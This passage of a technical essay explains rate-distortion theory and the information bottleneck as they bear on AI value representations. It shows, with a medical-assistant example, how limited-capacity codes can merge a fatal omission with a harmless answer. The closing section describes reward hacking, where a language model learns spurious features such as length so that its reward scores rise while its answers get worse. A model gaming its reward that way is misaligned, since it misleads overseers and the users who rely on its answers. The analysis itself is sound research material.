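In the hospital example, a simplified model could falsely predict that the patient with the uncertain reaction will certainly have mild itching. Under the original values, it would still give the correct value of 2 for taking both drugs. Under the revised values, where a bad rash is −6, it would also give 2, but the correct value is −1. The simplified and true models are therefore equivalent for the original values, but not for a set that includes the revised ones. Equivalence also depends on which policies are considered. If the only policy is to refer every patient, the simplified model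 can be wrong about everything the drugs do together and still be equivalent.

Grimm and colleagues proved that if the sets of policies and value functions include every possible one, only the true model qualifies. A system can therefore simplify its model only if someone has restricted what it may have to do or value. The cautious rule for several moral theories would include a value function for each, and each one added can rule out some simplifications.

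Arumugam and Van Roy also allow approximate equivalence. In their example, a system faces N separate problems at once, and the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. The system can reasonably learn the first few problems and ignore the rest, whose rewards are small. How many it can ignore depends on their combined reward, because many small losses can add up to a large one. With 1,000 problems, the last 900 each give less than 0.01 per step, but together they give up to 2.3 of a possible 7.5.

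### Compressing for tasks nobody has listed

Developers often build a representation before they know all the tasks they will use it for. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) worked out how many bits such a representation needs if all the future tasks have something in common. Their tasks are predictions, such as whether a picture shows a dog.

1. Fix the transformations that every task ignores. For pictures these might be small shifts or changes of brightness. Two cases are equivalent if such transformations turn one into the other, and this divides all cases into groups.
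2. Admit a task only if its answer has the same probabilities for all cases in a group.
3. Measure a code by the task on which it does worst. For each task, compare the best possible prediction from the code with the best possible prediction from the full case. The measure is the largest increase in logarithmic loss, the kind that developers use to train reward models, here counted in bits.
4. Find the hardest task. It is to say which group the case belongs to, written M(X). Anyone who knows the group can do every admitted task as well as someone who sees the whole case. Since naming the group is itself an admitted task, the code cannot get away with less.
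5. Count the bits. Naming the group takes H(M(X)) bits on average, where H is entropy. If developers accept an increase in loss of up to δ bits on every task, the minimum rate is

H(M(X)) − δ,

or zero if δ is larger than H(M(X)).

The last step uses rate-distortion theory, which gives the lowest rate that keeps distortion below a chosen limit. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, recording 100 fair coin flips in order takes 100 bits. If no task depends on the order, recording the number of heads is enough and takes about 4.4 bits.

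The savings for real images can also be large. Dubois and colleagues built a compressor on CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, which in effect treats an image and its caption as equivalent. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the compressor's codes were more than 1,000 times smaller than JPEG files. A classifier using these codes was right 76.3% of the time, against 76.1% for a comparable model that saw the uncompressed images. They also compressed handwritten digits under three sets of transformations, each of which preserved the digit's identity but discarded more of the image than the last. The rate fell from 185.3 bits to 79.0 and then to 5.7, close to the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten digits.

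For moral judgments, most of the difficulty lies in deciding which transformations are irrelevant. The theorem takes these as given, but choosing them is itself a moral judgment. If each of the medical assistant's four answers appears equally often in British and American spelling, recording everything takes 2.58 bits. A developer who declares spelling irrelevant reduces this to 1.58 bits and probably harms nobody. Treating answers C and D as paraphrases too reduces it by another 0.01 bits. The guarantee then covers every task that ignores the missing warning, but it doesn't cover predicting whether the patient will survive.

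Transformations that look harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. If x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is equivalent to z. Suppose a developer decides that changing a dose by one milligram never matters. A chain of 495 such changes would link 5 milligrams to 500 and put all the doses in that range in one group. A developer listing safe transformations therefore has to consider everything they can do in sequence, and restrict each one to the contexts where it is harmless.

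The tolerance δ must be chosen carefully even when the list is right. Because D is so rare, merging C with D raises the loss on the hardest task by only about 0.01 bits, and any δ larger than this allows the merger. With δ = 0, the code has to keep every difference between groups that can occur, no matter how rare.

If someone later adds a task that depends on a discarded difference, the code cannot support it. For example, Dubois and colleagues note that it may not be possible to mark the outlines of objects in an image using a code that keeps only what a caption would describe. They suggest keeping one original copy of the data and compressing the duplicates. Developers of a value representation can take a similar precaution by storing the full cases along with their codes, so that they can encode the cases again if they discover a mistake.

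### Refining the code during learning

A system that still has access to the full cases can begin with a coarse code and add distinctions as it learns. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for when to do so. It rests on a bound for the error in the system's value estimates:

error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error is how much the estimates would still change under another round of planning with the current code. The abstraction error comes from merging, and Rosas measures it with a bisimulation metric, which gives a distance between two state-action pairs. This distance combines the difference in their immediate rewards with how far apart their likely next states are, so it is zero when the pairs have the same consequences for planning.

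Suppose γ is 0.9, the abstraction error is 0.05 and the learning error is 1. The bound is then 10.5, and nearly all of it comes from incomplete learning. Once the learning error falls to 0.05, the bound is 1, and further learning with the same code can at best halve it. Rosas's rule is to switch to a finer code at about this point.

Rosas tested the rule on three small standard problems and measured what share of the distinctions between state-action pairs the code kept when the system first reached the best possible performance. The code kept 32% in Four Rooms, a navigation task, 16% in Taxi, where the system picks up and delivers a passenger, and 13% in DoorKey, where it fetches a key to open a door. Exact bisimulation could not merge any states in these problems. A looser exact method, called MDP homomorphism, also matches actions that play the same role under different names, such as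 stepping forward with the left leg or the right. It kept 95% in Four Rooms, 33% in Taxi and 20% in DoorKey. The adaptive codes could be smaller because they allowed value errors that did not change the best policy. How coarse a code could be depended on the task, and in Taxi performance improved only once the codes were fairly detailed.

These problems are small enough to list every state, and their rewards and transitions are known. A system that learns values from people has to estimate the rewards first, and the distance between two cases depends on that estimate. If the learned reward is the same for C and D and the model predicts the same consequences for both, the distance between them is zero, and further refinement will not separate them. Rosas's method also builds its codes by minimising the average distance over the cases the system is expected to meet, because finding the worst-case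 distance often takes too much computation. A rare case can therefore stay merged with a common one even when the distance between them is large.

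## How limited capacity selects which distinctions survive

Rate-distortion theory describes which distinctions an optimal code of limited capacity discards, given how often each case occurs and how bad each error is. Whether a rare, high-stakes case stays distinct can depend on seemingly technical details, such as whether the limit applies to the number of codewords or to the average number of bits.

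### The rate-distortion function

The theory starts from a distortion measure d(x, z), which quantifies how bad it is to represent case x by code z. Shannon introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) as a measure of "how undesirable it is" to receive one message when the sender meant another. For a value representation, a natural choice is the squared difference between the true value of the case and the score its code leads to. Scoring an answer worth 4 as 3 gives a distortion of 1, and scoring one worth −10 as 0 gives a distortion of 100.

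The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a limit L:

R(L) = min I(X; Z), over all codes for which the average of d(X, Z) is at most L.

The encoding may be partly random, so a case x gets each code z with some probability p(z|x). For the medical assistant's four answers, zero distortion requires the full entropy of 1.58 bits. With zero bits, every answer gets the same score. The best single score is the average value, 2.09, which gives an average squared error of 3.23.

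Between these two ends the curve is convex, so the first bits remove more distortion than later ones. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, also derive an exact formula for a value that follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ²:

R(L) = ½ log₂(σ² / L) for L up to σ², and zero above that.

Each extra bit divides the squared error by four. In general, a system reaches this limit only by encoding many cases together. If it encodes each value separately with one bit, the lowest possible error is 0.36σ² instead of 0.25σ². A system that has to score each answer as it arrives will therefore usually do somewhat worse than R(L).

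Developers often know a representation's capacity and want to know its distortion. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes a function for this case. It is the inverse of the rate-distortion function and gives the least distortion possible at a given rate.

### The form of the best code

To find the best code, one minimises the rate plus β times the average distortion. The number β says how much rate one would pay to avoid a unit of distortion. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

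p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−β d(x, z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(−β d(x, z′)),

where p(z) is how often the system uses code z overall and the sum runs over all codes z′. A case is therefore more likely to get a code that represents it well, but also more likely to get a code that is already common, because common codes take fewer bits.

Suppose C and D each have a code with the correct score, and C's code has frequency 0.399 while D's has frequency 0.001. Giving D the code for C causes a distortion of 100. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor for this error is e^(−10), or about 0.00005, so D gets its own code 98% of the time even though C's code is 399 times as common. At β = 0.02, the factor is e^(−2), or about 0.14, and D gets its own code only 2% of the time.

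The formula is circular, since p(z) depends on the probabilities p(z|x) that it is supposed to determine. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm solves this by alternating between the two:

1. Choose β, a list of possible codes and a starting frequency p(z) for each.
2. Calculate p(z|x) for every case from the formula.
3. Recalculate each code's frequency as p(z) = Σ p(x) p(z|x).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

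Neither step can increase the quantity being minimised, and the result converges to a point on the rate-distortion curve. Other values of β give the other points. In the example with β = 0.02, step 3 makes D's code rarer, so it is less likely to be chosen in the next round and eventually disappears.

*Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) uses this algorithm to determine how much a system should learn about its environment before acting. The designer sets only β, which specifies how much worse than the best action the chosen action may be in exchange for having less to learn.

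In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated a system that was penalized for using information. It chose among three actions with uncertain rewards, whose expected values were −1, 0 and 1. When the penalty was small, it chose each action about as often as that action was likely to be the best. As the penalty grew, it stopped choosing the first action, then the second, until it always took the third. It no longer responded to the possibility that another action was actually better. At very large penalties it chose at random, probably because the algorithm stopped too early, since always taking the third action also uses no information and has a higher expected reward.

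### Four answers and three codes

With a fixed number of codes, the best code comes from comparing mergers directly. Take two answers with frequencies p₁ and p₂ whose values differ by g. Under squared error, their best shared score is their average value, weighted by frequency. The first answer's score is then off by g × p₂/(p₁ + p₂) and the second's by g × p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Squaring these errors, multiplying each by its frequency and adding them gives the cost of the merger:

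p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂) × g².

For the medical assistant's answers, the six possible mergers cost:

| Merger | Gap in value | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 10 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.15 |
| B and D | 13 | 0.17 |
| A and D | 14 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 3 | 1.54 |
| A and C | 4 | 2.74 |

With three codes, the best choice is therefore to merge C with D. The system can still distinguish a clear answer from a long-winded one, but it can no longer distinguish a harmless answer from one that omits a fatal drug interaction. Both C and D get a score of −0.025, which is almost exactly right for C and almost ten points too high for D.

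The result depends on how common D is. If D becomes more frequent and C correspondingly less so, D keeps its own code once it makes up about one in 660 answers, because merging A with B then adds less error than merging C with D. At the original frequency of one in a thousand, D would have to be worth less than about −12.3 to keep its own code. For very rare answers, the error from merging with C is close to the answer's frequency times the squared gap between their values, so an answer that appears once in a million times would have to be worth almost 400 points less than C to stay separate.

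In practice, a system may not find the best code, so which distinction it loses can depend on where training began. Cover and Thomas describe Lloyd's algorithm, which assigns each case to the nearest score, moves each score to the average of its cases, and repeats until it reaches a local minimum. Starting with scores of 4, 3 and 0, it merges C with D. If it starts with 3.5, 0 and −10 instead, the scores don't move and A stays merged with B, although the average error is higher than when C and D are merged.

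### Limiting codes and limiting bits

If the limit is on the average number of bits, the opposite merger is better under the same distortion measure. A distinction that rarely comes up takes very few bits on average, as long as the system can use longer descriptions for rarer answers or encode many answers together.

| Merger | Average squared error | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.10 | 1.57 |
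| A and B | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| None | 0 | 1.58 |

Merging C with D saves only 0.01 bits, while merging A with B saves 0.6 bits. Per bit saved, ignoring the fatal omission adds about 40 times as much error as ignoring the difference in style.

The same thing happens when the codes can have any score and β rises from zero. At first all four answers share a code. D gets its own code at a β of about 0.047, C separates from A and B at about 0.16, and A and B separate only at 2. If the limit is on average bits, the best code distinguishes the fatal omission first, so it loses that distinction last as capacity shrinks.

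*Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) covers cases that come from several groups, each with its own normal distribution. Once the code records which group a case belongs to, a single limit on average error allows the same error level in every group, whatever its frequency. Halving a group's frequency halves both its contribution to the average error and the average number of bits spent on it, so the best trade-off between error and bits for that group stays the same.

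A form with three severity ratings limits the number of codes, and so does a memory slot with the same number of bits for every case. A training penalty on average information is closer to a limit on bits. Distinctions that apply only to rare cases are much more likely to be lost when the number of codes is limited, because a code for a rare case takes up as much room as a code for a common one.

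### Three values and two bits

A small difference in value can also be lost because that aspect of value varies little from case to case. Suppose an answer's usefulness, politeness and safety are independent and normally distributed, with variances 4, 1 and 0.25. Safety has the smallest variance because nearly all answers are about equally safe. The code has two bits in total, and distortion is the sum of the three squared errors.

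Each bit spent on a component divides its error by four, so the next bit should always go where the remaining error is largest. The result is called reverse water-filling. Every component with a variance above a common level θ gets enough bits to bring its error down to θ, and the others get none. Here the level is 0.5:

- Usefulness gets ½ log₂(4 / 0.5) = 1.5 bits.
- Politeness gets ½ log₂(1 / 0.5) = 0.5 bits.
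- Safety has a variance of only 0.25, so it gets none.

The code then represents every answer as having average safety. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) points out that at very low rates, only the component with the largest variance gets any bits. In this example, usefulness gets all of the first bit, and safety gets none until the budget exceeds three bits.

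Suppose a squared error about safety counts eight times as much as one about usefulness or politeness. This has the same effect on the allocation as raising the variance of safety from 0.25 to 2. Usefulness, politeness and safety then get 1.17, 0.17 and 0.67 bits, respectively. Safety gets some bits at any weight above 2.

Engineers use the same calculation to shrink trained networks by storing their weights, the numbers learned in training, less precisely. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Rate Distortion For Model Compression*, prove it for linear models, where an error in a weight matters in proportion to the average square of the input that the weight multiplies. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, apply it to language models, estimating which errors matter from a sample of text known as calibration data (the Wikitext-2 dataset for the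 model Llama-3-8B). Weights needed mainly for questions about drug interactions will therefore seem unimportant if the calibration data contain few such questions.

### Weights, worst cases and separate limits

Weighting errors by their stakes is the simplest remedy for losing an important distinction. In the example with three codes, a weight of just over 1.5 on errors about D separates D from C. A and B then share a score of 3.5. This uses the same number of codes and fewer bits on average. But the weight has to grow as the case gets rarer, to about 1,500 if D appears once in a million. A developer therefore needs to know that the case exists and roughly how rare it is.

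The weight must multiply the error. Adding a fixed penalty every time D occurs, whatever its code, does not change the best code, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for p(z|x) and cancels. Cover and Thomas give a version of this result as an exercise.

Another remedy is to limit the largest error instead of the average. With three codes, merging A with B leaves a largest error of 0.5, while merging C with D leaves one of 5 even with the best shared score, so the system keeps D separate no matter how rare it is. Cover and Thomas note that the standard theory does not directly apply to this criterion, but for a single value with a known range, the number of codes needed is easy to calculate. Scoring every value between 0 and 4 to within 0.5 takes four codes, or two bits. Extending the range down to −10 raises this to 14 codes, or 3.8 bits if all codes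 have the same length. Halving the permitted error adds one bit.

No finite set of codes can meet a worst-case limit on error for normally distributed values, because those values have no upper or lower bound. Even when the range is finite, the limit makes the system use capacity on every possible case, however unlikely. It also treats a code that makes one error of 5 the same as a code that makes that error on every case. But a worst-case limit needs no estimate of how often each case occurs. *On Communication of Analog Data From a Bounded Source Space* describes average distortion as a meaningful criterion when the source has a known probability distribution, but developers rarely know the distribution of questions a system will receive.

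Some criteria combine worst-case and average error. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues consider a distortion measure that finds the largest squared error in value across all states, actions and time steps, then averages it over the environments the system might be in. This measure doesn't discount errors in rare states, but it gives little weight to environments that seem improbable.

Developers can also set a separate error limit for each value. Suppose they require the squared error for safety to be at most 0.125, half its variance. Meeting this limit takes 0.5 bits. If the total stays at two bits, the errors for usefulness and politeness rise from 0.5 to 0.71. The table compares four ways to divide the same two bits, with the components in the order usefulness, politeness and safety.

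| Rule | Bits | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total error | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Safety errors count eight times | 1.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.79, 0.79, 0.10 |
| Safety error at most 0.125 | 1.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.125 |
| Equal bits for each | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.59, 0.40, 0.10 |

To protect safety without making the other two less accurate, the developers would have to add 0.67 bits to match the second row's safety error, or 0.5 bits to match the third's.

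Limiting the error on safety has the same effect as giving safety a weight of about 5.7, so developers can set a weight by deciding how much error they can tolerate. This is often easier than deciding how many errors about politeness are as bad as one about safety. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) derives a similar allocation for codes that must describe both observed data and the hidden state behind them, in which each component gets its own weighted water level. Developers who don't know which values matter most can use a cruder safeguard and give every value the same number of bits. This raises the total squared error from 1.25 to 2.08, but no value is lost entirely.

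Separate limits for groups of people can add very few bits if the budget restricts the average number of bits per person. Consider a group that makes up 1% of patients. Recording whether a patient belongs to it takes 0.08 bits on average. Using one more bit to describe a normally distributed value for each member then divides their squared error by four and adds only 0.01 bits to the average. If every patient's code must have the same length, that additional bit makes every code one bit longer.

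### What the distortion measure decides

All these results depend on the distortion measure, which the mathematics does not determine. Squared error is convenient, but it treats one ten-point error as equal to a hundred one-point errors. Other measures weight large and small errors differently. The next table gives the distortion from each of the two mergers under five measures, along with the best shared score if C and D are merged. Distortions are comparable only within a row.

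| What counts as distortion | Merging A and B | Merging C and D | Score given to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong score counts as 1 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Size of the error | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.025 |
| Fourth power of the error | 0.04 | 6.8 | −1.2 |
| Largest error | 0.5 | 5 | −5 |

Under the first three measures, a system with three codes stops distinguishing the fatal omission, and under the last two it stops distinguishing the difference in style. The frequencies and values are the same in every row, so the choice of measure must rest on how one weighs a rare disaster against many small mistakes. An average can let small gains in accuracy on many cases outweigh a terrible error on one, while a worst-case limit ignores how many cases a smaller error affects. These problems closely parallel Sen's objections to utilitarianism and leximin.

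Shannon notes that a distortion measure also need not be symmetric, so receiving y when the sender meant x may be worse than the reverse. An asymmetric measure seems right for the medical assistant. Scoring D as if it were C may lead the assistant to give an answer that kills someone, whereas scoring C as if it were D only makes it avoid a harmless but unhelpful answer. Squared error is symmetric, so it assigns both mistakes the same distortion of 100.

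Engineers who compress sound face the same choice, but they can test a measure against what listeners hear. Cover and Thomas point out that shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, though listeners hear almost no difference. Shannon proposed measuring the share of words that listeners misunderstand, a share that experiments could determine.

There is no agreed test for moral errors. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that people who see the same event differ in which errors they notice and how serious they think those errors are. In a public controversy, one person may see a safety risk where another sees a civil-rights issue. A developer who uses squared error takes a side in such disagreements, even if they chose the formula only because it is easy to work with. The information bottleneck doesn't require a distortion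 formula, but someone still has to choose the label that the code should predict.

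## What the information bottleneck counts as relevant

In place of a distortion measure, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed naming a second variable and counting as relevant whatever helps to predict it. Call this variable the label, Y. For a reward model it could be a rater's choice between two answers. With X as the case and Z as its code, the best code minimises

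I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y).

The first term is the rate, and I(Z; Y) is the number of bits the code gives about the label. An extra bit about the label improves the objective if it adds fewer than β bits to the rate. At β = 0 every case gets the same code, and as β grows the code keeps more of what helps predict the label.

### Distance measured in labels

Tishby and colleagues proved that the best code satisfies

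p(z|x) = p(z) 2^(−β D(x, z)) / Σ p(z′) 2^(−β D(x, z′)).

This is the rate-distortion formula again, with powers of 2 because D is in bits. The distortion D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the label probabilities for case x with the average label probabilities of the cases that share code z:

D(x, z) = Σ p(y|x) log₂(p(y|x) / p(y|z)).

D is the average increase in logarithmic loss from predicting the label with the code's probabilities instead of the case's own. If raters pick one of two answers 90% of the time and the case's code gives that answer a probability of 50%, D is 0.53 bits. If the two sets of probabilities match, D is zero.

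Averaged over all cases, D equals I(X; Y) − I(Z; Y), the information about the label that the code loses. Since I(X; Y) depends only on the data, minimising the rate plus β times the average distortion also minimises the original objective. The survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that researchers worked out this connection with coding under logarithmic loss only later.

Unlike an ordinary distortion measure, D changes as cases move between groups, because p(y|z) changes with them. The information bottleneck algorithm therefore adds a third step to Blahut-Arimoto that recalculates the label probabilities for each code. The algorithm still converges, but different starting points can lead to different codes.

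### The coarsest code that loses nothing

A code is a sufficient statistic for the label if it gives as much information about the label as the case itself does. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) describes the minimal sufficient statistic as the coarsest such code. It merges two cases exactly when they give the label the same probabilities. In one of the paper's tasks, each case was a pattern of 12 points on a sphere, and rotating the pattern never changed the label. The 4,096 possible patterns therefore fell into 64 groups, and a code could discard everything except the group.

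Two real cases seldom have exactly the same label probabilities, so a code that loses no information about the label would merge very few cases. The bottleneck also merges cases whose label probabilities are close, and β determines how close they have to be.

As β rises from zero, groups split at particular values. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) gives a critical value of 6.25 for two equally common cases, one labeled "yes" 70% of the time and the other 30%. The best code ignores the difference between them until β passes that value, then gradually separates them as β rises further. For symmetric pairs like this one, the critical value is 1 divided by the square of the gap in probability, so it is 1.56 for a 90–10 pair and 2,500 for a 51–49 pair. In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, Wu and Fischer (2020) found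 similar jumps in image classifiers, each occurring when the model began to learn a new class.

### How much of the stakes reaches the labels

The objective has no term for how good or bad a case is. The stakes affect the code only if they change the label probabilities, and in preference data that change is often small.

Suppose raters compare each of the medical assistant's answers with A, notice the omission in D, and choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. They prefer C to A 1.8% of the time and D to A about once in 1.2 million comparisons. Giving D the code for C then loses only 0.026 bits of information, although D is ten points worse. If the raters compare each answer with C instead, they prefer A 98.2% of the time and B 95.3% of the time, so giving A the code for B loses 0.018 bits. The loss for the ten-point gap between C and D is therefore about one and a half times the loss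 for the one-point gap between A and B, whereas under squared error it would be a hundred times as large.

Lowering D's value further, even to −1,000, would not raise the divergence above 0.026 bits, because raters already almost never prefer D to A. Giving C the code for D produces a larger divergence, 0.23 bits. But C is 399 times as common as D, so a shared code will predict raters' choices about C almost exactly.

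In a fuller comparison, raters judge each answer against one drawn at random from the assistant's usual mix. Merging A with B then loses 0.016 bits of information about the rater's choice, while merging C with D loses 0.0004. With only three codes, the bottleneck therefore merges C with D and discards the fatal omission, as squared error did.

With a limit on average bits, squared error strongly favoured keeping C and D apart. The bottleneck also penalises average bits, but it favours this separation much less strongly. If a code must either merge a pair completely or keep it apart, separating A from B is worthwhile once β exceeds 37. The threshold for C and D depends on how often raters notice the omission.

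| Share of comparisons in which raters notice the omission | β above which separating C and D is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| All | 23 |
| Half | 126 |
| 13% | about 2,000 |
| None | no value |

If raters overlook the omission in more than about one comparison in seven, C and D merge before A and B do. The 13% row uses the rate at which the grader with the simpler rubric recorded harm in Gringras's study. If raters never notice the omission, C and D have identical label probabilities, and the formula for p(z|x) gives them the same code at every β. Neither more capacity nor more data from the same raters would separate them.

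### Features that can replace each other

When two features predict the label equally well, a code can drop either one. Suppose half of the answers in a dataset contain a safety warning, and those same answers, and no others, have the heading "Important". Raters approve of 90% of the answers with a warning and 10% of those without. A code that records only the warning uses one bit and carries 0.53 bits of information about approval. A code that records only the heading has the same rate and carries the same information, so the two codes score equally on the objective, even though the warning is the reason for the approval.

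If the heading and warning agree in 99% of answers rather than all of them, the heading alone still gives 0.51 bits of information about the approval. Recording both takes 1.08 bits and gives no more information about the approval than the warning alone, so the minimal code leaves the heading out. But a system that learns the heading first gains only 0.025 bits by switching to the warning.

Compression also removes a useful safeguard. If later answers had headings without warnings, a code that kept both features would still record whether a warning was present, but the bottleneck penalizes that extra detail.

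### What a different label would keep

The choice of label determines what the code can discard, as the choice of distortion measure did before. In an example from Tishby and colleagues, a code for recorded speech can discard the speaker's voice if the label is the transcript, and most of the words if the label is the speaker's identity. For the medical assistant, each of the following labels has its own coarsest code that loses no information about that label.

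| Label | Groups | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice by a rater who notices the omission | A; B; C; D | 1.58 |
| Choice by a rater who overlooks it | A; B; C and D | 1.57 |
| Whether the answer settles the patient's question | A and B; C and D | 0.97 |
| Whether a patient who relies on the answer dies | A, B and C; D | 0.01 |

The last label keeps only the distinction that matters most. A developer could require the code to predict both this label and the raters' choices. All four answers then stay separate at a high enough β, even if the raters overlook the omission. Separating C from D becomes worthwhile as soon as β exceeds 1, because which of the two the patient received can be identified with certainty from the outcome.

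This improvement comes from a reliable record of the outcome, but the objective still doesn't measure how bad the outcome is. If D caused a sneeze instead of a death and the label recorded sneezes, every number would be the same. Developers who want a rare disaster to count for more than a rare sneeze have to add a weight, as in rate-distortion theory.

### Labels without noise

The threshold of 1 reflects a more general difficulty with labels that the case determines completely, which Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) studied in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*. For such labels, an efficient code gains one bit about the label for every bit of rate, until it specifies the label exactly. The best code therefore keeps nothing when β is below 1 and the whole label when β is above 1. Groups no longer split one at a time, so a developer cannot raise β slowly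 to see which distinctions appear first.

Some codes that the information bottleneck counts as optimal at intermediate rates are useless. One copies the label in a random half of cases and leaves the rest blank. It scores as well as a code with the same rate that consistently merges similar cases. If the label were death, this code would record the fatal omission for some patients and lose it for others who received the same answer.

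To reach the intermediate codes, Kolchinsky and colleagues penalised the square of the rate. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network went from ten groups to six, then three, then one as the penalty grew. One of the three-group codes put 1 in one group, 7 in another, and the other eight digits in the third. Other runs with the same penalty produced different groups. The digits are about equally common, so any split into groups of eight, one and one gives nearly the same result. If the labels were ten kinds of harm, which kinds the code confuses could also depend on chance.

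The problem is milder where raters disagree, because their choices are noisy. But most training sets contain each input only once, with one label, so within the data the input determines the label, as it does in preference datasets that record a single choice for each pair. Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that the difficulties remain in approximate form when labels are nearly certain, as they are for pairs with a large gap in value.

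### The version that developers can train

Calculating the bottleneck exactly requires knowing how often each code occurs and how probable each label is given that code. This is usually infeasible when the codes are long lists of numbers. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced both quantities with approximations that work with neural networks, and some reward models now use their method.

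One network, the encoder, turns each case into a mean and a spread for every number in the code, and the system draws the code at random from that distribution. A second network, the decoder, predicts the label from the code. Training minimises the average of

−log q(y|z) + λ D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)],

where q(y|z) is the decoder's prediction and r(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal one. The number λ is the price of rate, so it corresponds to 1/β and a larger λ means more compression. Using q in place of the true label probabilities can only underestimate what the code gives about the label. Using r in place of the true code frequencies can only overestimate the average rate. The loss is therefore a pessimistic stand-in for the original objective.

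In this version, cases merge when the distributions of their codes overlap. A code number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 uses no bits, but its distribution is the same for every case. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 uses 3.3 bits and is easy to tell apart from the rest. Two cases stay distinct if their means are far apart compared with their spreads, and training separates them this way only if the better prediction of the label outweighs the extra bits.

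On MNIST, the method reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. The best results came from codes carrying roughly 10 to 100 bits, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. When λ rose above about 0.01, the codes carried too little information to distinguish ten digits, and the error rate rose sharply. In a version with only two numbers per code, almost all information about the digit disappeared once λ passed a critical value. A developer who sets λ slightly too high can therefore lose many distinctions at once.

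### Whether ordinary networks compress

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that networks learn bottleneck codes even without a penalty on rate, which is how most networks are trained. They trained small networks on the task with 12 points and estimated the information in each layer by sorting every unit's output into 30 bins. Information about the label rose quickly at first. Then, for most of the training, information about the input fell. They believed that this second phase largely explained why networks do well on new cases.

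Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and then changed the function each unit applies to its input. The original function, tanh, flattens at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, most outputs fall in the two outermost bins, so the estimate falls towards one bit per unit. With ReLU, a more common function with no upper limit, the estimate kept rising. Some networks did well on new cases without compressing, and others compressed but did not do well. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, however, the hidden layers did lose information about them, while learning the task rather than in a later phase.

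According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), defenders of the theory replied that the critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the exact quantity could not have settled the dispute. A tanh network without noise almost always gives different inputs at least slightly different codes, so with 4,096 equally likely inputs, each layer keeps all 12 bits throughout training. The binned estimates fell because the codes for inputs with the same label moved closer together. This clustering is what matters for a value representation, because nearly identical codes lead to nearly identical scores.

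Later results still depend on how compression is measured. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested five activation functions and found compression under the standard measure only with tanh. They found it with all five under a new measure based on synergy. Synergy is the information that features give only in combination, as consent and harm do in the hospital example.

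*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, measured whole language models. It compared the direction of each internal vector with 100 random directions per layer to estimate how much information the vectors carry about the text just before a point and the text just after it. In OLMo2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both quantities rose at first. Later in training, the vectors lost information about the preceding text and came closer to carrying one bit about the following text for every bit about the preceding text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, both quantities also rose at first, but the model then drifted away from this ratio.

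Across 47 models, those closer to the ratio tended to do better on six standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. Conklin and colleagues call models near the ratio optimally compressed, but they could not compute the true bottleneck curve for data of this size and used a straight line instead. Most of their estimates also use only one to three neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words), although the vectors depend on all the preceding text. The results are good evidence of a common pattern in larger models, but they don't show that the models have discarded exactly what is irrelevant.

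The label in that analysis is the text that follows, which isn't a record of what anyone values. Conklin and colleagues therefore also measured how much information the vectors carry about whether raters preferred or rejected an answer. This measure correlated with benchmark results even more strongly, at 0.76, perhaps partly because raters in that dataset also preferred answers that were more correct. Further training after the main phase consistently increased this information in Llama models, but in Gemma models only in the latest generation. The measure is an average over 10,000 samples, so a model could score very well and still give C and D almost the same vector.

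*What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that a real network, unlike the ideal code, can lose information that the label depends on and keep information irrelevant to it. A developer therefore cannot tell from the training labels alone which cases a particular model has merged.

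## Reward models trained with an information bottleneck

Reward models often pick up spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but are not reasons for the preference. Raters tend to prefer detailed answers, for example, and detailed answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length. This matters most when developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. The language model can learn to produce the spurious feature, so that its scores rise while its answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

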